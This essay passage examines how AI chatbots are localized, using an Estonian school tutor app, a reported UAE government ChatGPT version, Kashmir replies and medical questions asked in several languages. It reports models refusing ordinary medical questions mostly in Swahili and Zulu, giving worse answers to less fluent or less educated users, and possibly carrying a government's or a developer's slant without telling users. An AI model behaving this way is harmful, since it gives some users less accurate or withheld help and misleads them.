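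### An Estonian school app and an Emirati chatbot

OpenAI's main example of localization is a student app in Estonia. It belongs to AI Leap, a national programme that began with all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the app gives short answers and replies only in Estonian except in language lessons. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme continually tests the app against them.

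These changes go well beyond tone, because the student doesn't immediately get the essay, but they don't alter any facts about Greek gods. OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance has no obvious place for changes in what a model will do for its user. The commitments in the table may not settle the matter, since the app runs on ChatGPT Edu, a product for institutions, which seems to put it in the right-hand column. Estonia is extending the programme across general and vocational education, according to a November 2026 notice from Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems.

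A reported plan for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a harder test of the policy. Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor news article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the UAE. It would suit the local dialect, political outlook and restrictions on speech. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. The most contentious detail, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, came from one unnamed person who had worked on the project.

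The public would keep the global ChatGPT, with restrictions only on content that Emirati law prohibits. In May, OpenAI (2026) listed the UAE as a member of its education programme, but that is a separate project and isn't evidence that the government version went ahead.

If OpenAI supplied such a version to a government, its promise of objectivity probably wouldn't apply, because that promise covers products sold directly to consumers. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but the localization policy doesn't specify whether favouring a government's political line counts as manipulation.

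Fine-tuning also makes omissions harder to disclose. When a filter deletes a passage, software can record the deletion and add a notice, but a model trained to avoid a subject may never write the passage, so there is no deletion to record. OpenAI could train the model to write the notice itself, but users would then depend on the model to recognise its own omissions.

### Where tone becomes substance

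A contested border shows how much a writer can change without stating anything false. Suppose users in India and Pakistan ask which country Kashmir belongs to and get these invented replies:

| Reader | Reply |
|---|---|
| In India | India, Pakistan and China each control part of Kashmir. Its ruler signed an agreement to join India in 1947. |
| In Pakistan | India, Pakistan and China each control part of Kashmir. Most of its people were Muslim in 1947, and the vote on its future that the UN called for in 1948 has never taken place. |

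The two replies have the same tone, and every sentence in them is true, so a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would find no errors. But the first reply makes India's claim look stronger, and the second makes Pakistan's look stronger. The Model Spec counts selective emphasis as a way of steering users, so both replies should fail.

Including all the facts in both replies would remove most of the problem, but the writer would still have to decide how much space to give each side. The Model Spec tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But most Indians accept India's claim and most Pakistanis reject it, so a model that measured acceptance among the reader's compatriots would produce something like the two replies above. For the rule to produce the same balance everywhere, OpenAI would have to specify whose acceptance counts.

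Some medical advice has to differ between countries. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, wants the app to direct students in distress to Estonia's emergency number, 112, and to local youth services. Generic advice to call 911 would be wrong there. A strict ban on changing content would forbid this correction, so such a ban makes sense only for claims whose truth doesn't depend on where the reader is.

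Low blood sugar is as dangerous in Jakarta as in Chicago for someone who takes insulin and fasts all day, so the warning about it should not change with the audience. If the reader is a Muslim who asks about fasting in Ramadan, a good reply could keep that warning and add that Islamic law exempts people who are ill.

Tone alone could still weaken the warning. For a reader from a culture that values indirectness, a model might turn "Don't fast before you've seen your doctor" into "Some people find it helpful to ask a doctor". A reader used to indirect speech might still understand the warning, but another might think that seeing a doctor is optional. The warmth that Anthropic found in Claude's Hindi replies could mislead users in the same way. Researchers could test whether the substance has changed along with the tone by asking readers of each version what they think they should do and checking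 whether their answers differ.

Questions about religious law are difficult because a user may want a description or a ruling. Suppose a Muslim user asks whether a mortgage with interest is allowed. If the model replies "No, it is forbidden", it settles a religious question on the user's behalf. It could instead explain that most Islamic scholars forbid such loans, while some allow exceptions. That explanation is true whether or not the reader is Muslim, and it still gives this user the information they need. A user who follows a particular school of law can ask for that school's ruling, and the model can attribute it to the school.

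OpenAI recommends something close to the second reply. In an example from its Model Spec, a user asks what a jirga is (a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan). The approved answer explains why many communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some of their rulings conflict with national law or human rights. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them. The approved answer could go unchanged to an Afghan or an American, although an Afghan might not need the definition.

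### Worse answers for some users

A less educated reader may want simpler wording, but no theory of cultural adaptation justifies giving that reader less accurate answers. Yet Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models answered less accurately when the prompt described the user as less educated or less fluent in English.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) later tested the effect of how users write, rather than how a prompt describes them. They made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, varying features of non-native English such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation, and compared the replies of 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. Overall, the least fluent requests got substantially worse replies than the most fluent ones.

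Some matching of the user's style could be useful, since a reader who writes in simple English may prefer a simple explanation. This reason is weak for writing tasks, because someone who struggles with English and wants help with a job application probably needs the reply to be more fluent than the request.

Refusals can also vary with the user's language. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and counted replies that explicitly declined to answer and gave no useful information.

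| Model | All nine languages | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44% | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Based on the percentages, there were about 400 questions per language, so GPT-4o refused roughly 16 times, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. The numbers are small, but the concentration in two African languages is unlikely to be chance. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about twice, and in neither language. Outright refusals therefore look like a minor problem in these newer models, at least for medical questions. The count excludes vague or incomplete answers, which could do more harm because they are harder to notice.

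Zhou and colleagues varied the wording of requests and *HealMed* varied the language, so neither study can tell us whether current models still give worse answers to a user whom the prompt describes as uneducated. To test this, researchers would have to keep the question identical, change only the description, and count errors and refusals separately. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly, the user gets a correct answer to

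(1 − r) · a

of them. Suppose a is 80% for everyone, but the model refuses 10% of the questions from users described as less educated and none from the others. The less educated users get correct answers to only 72% of their questions. A benchmark that ignored refusals would report no difference.

The Model Spec's fairness rule covers part of this problem. In one of its examples, a model must give the same score to identical proofs by students named Mike and Maria. Fairness is a root rule, so no developer or government can override it by asking for a localized version.

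### Who speaks for a culture

Models lean towards Western values by default, so those who want local norms to govern content can point out that a government that accepts the standard version also accepts its assumptions. OpenAI partly agrees, since its localization policy says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", which is hard to achieve by changing only language and tone.

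This is a good argument for adapting advice on etiquette, schooling or family life, where the right answer often depends on what people nearby expect. It is a much weaker argument for adapting facts. If a model's account of history leans towards the American view, adding a second version that leans towards another government's view gives each country a different distortion. It would be better to correct the original account for everyone.

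Supporters of a single factual standard also worry about people whom local norms exclude. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates the law. The message is more honest than a silent omission, but the user still doesn't get an answer. But a single standard always includes moral judgements as well as facts. The Model Spec requires the model to state that slavery and genocide are wrong, but to discuss euthanasia in a balanced way. Few people would dispute the first judgement, but someone has to decide which moral questions to treat as settled, and an American company makes that decision for the Model Spec.

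A different objection is that neither a company nor a government is entitled to speak for a culture. One official version would hide disagreements within a country even if the officials were sincere. The officials may also have other interests. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and an investment company that G42 backs owns shares in OpenAI. The monarchy's political line may differ from what Emiratis believe, and most of the country's residents are foreigners.

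The difficulty also arises in democracies, as Estonia shows. Visak argues that if the country doesn't steer the use of AI in schools, the market and private companies will. But the app depends on a foreign model. The programme commissioned a risk assessment from ethicists at the University of Tartu. AI Leap's summary of it lists 12 risks, including "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company could convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The assessment also warns that a home-grown app might be less capable and less secure.

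Estonian experts, not students, decided how the app should teach. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report, gives the app an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. That score is lukewarm, but students may learn more from a tutor they find annoying, and we can't tell from the score whether the app's questions were what bothered them.

Letting users choose the perspective would answer much of the objection about who speaks for a culture. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users ask for the case for almost any point of view, and a reader who asks for a conservative Muslim view or a secular French one knows what they are getting. The Model Spec also lets outside developers set a viewpoint without telling the user, who can't correct for a slant they don't know about. In its example, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI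 acknowledges that the user may not know. Most users won't ask for a particular view and will still get whatever perspective the developer chose as the default.
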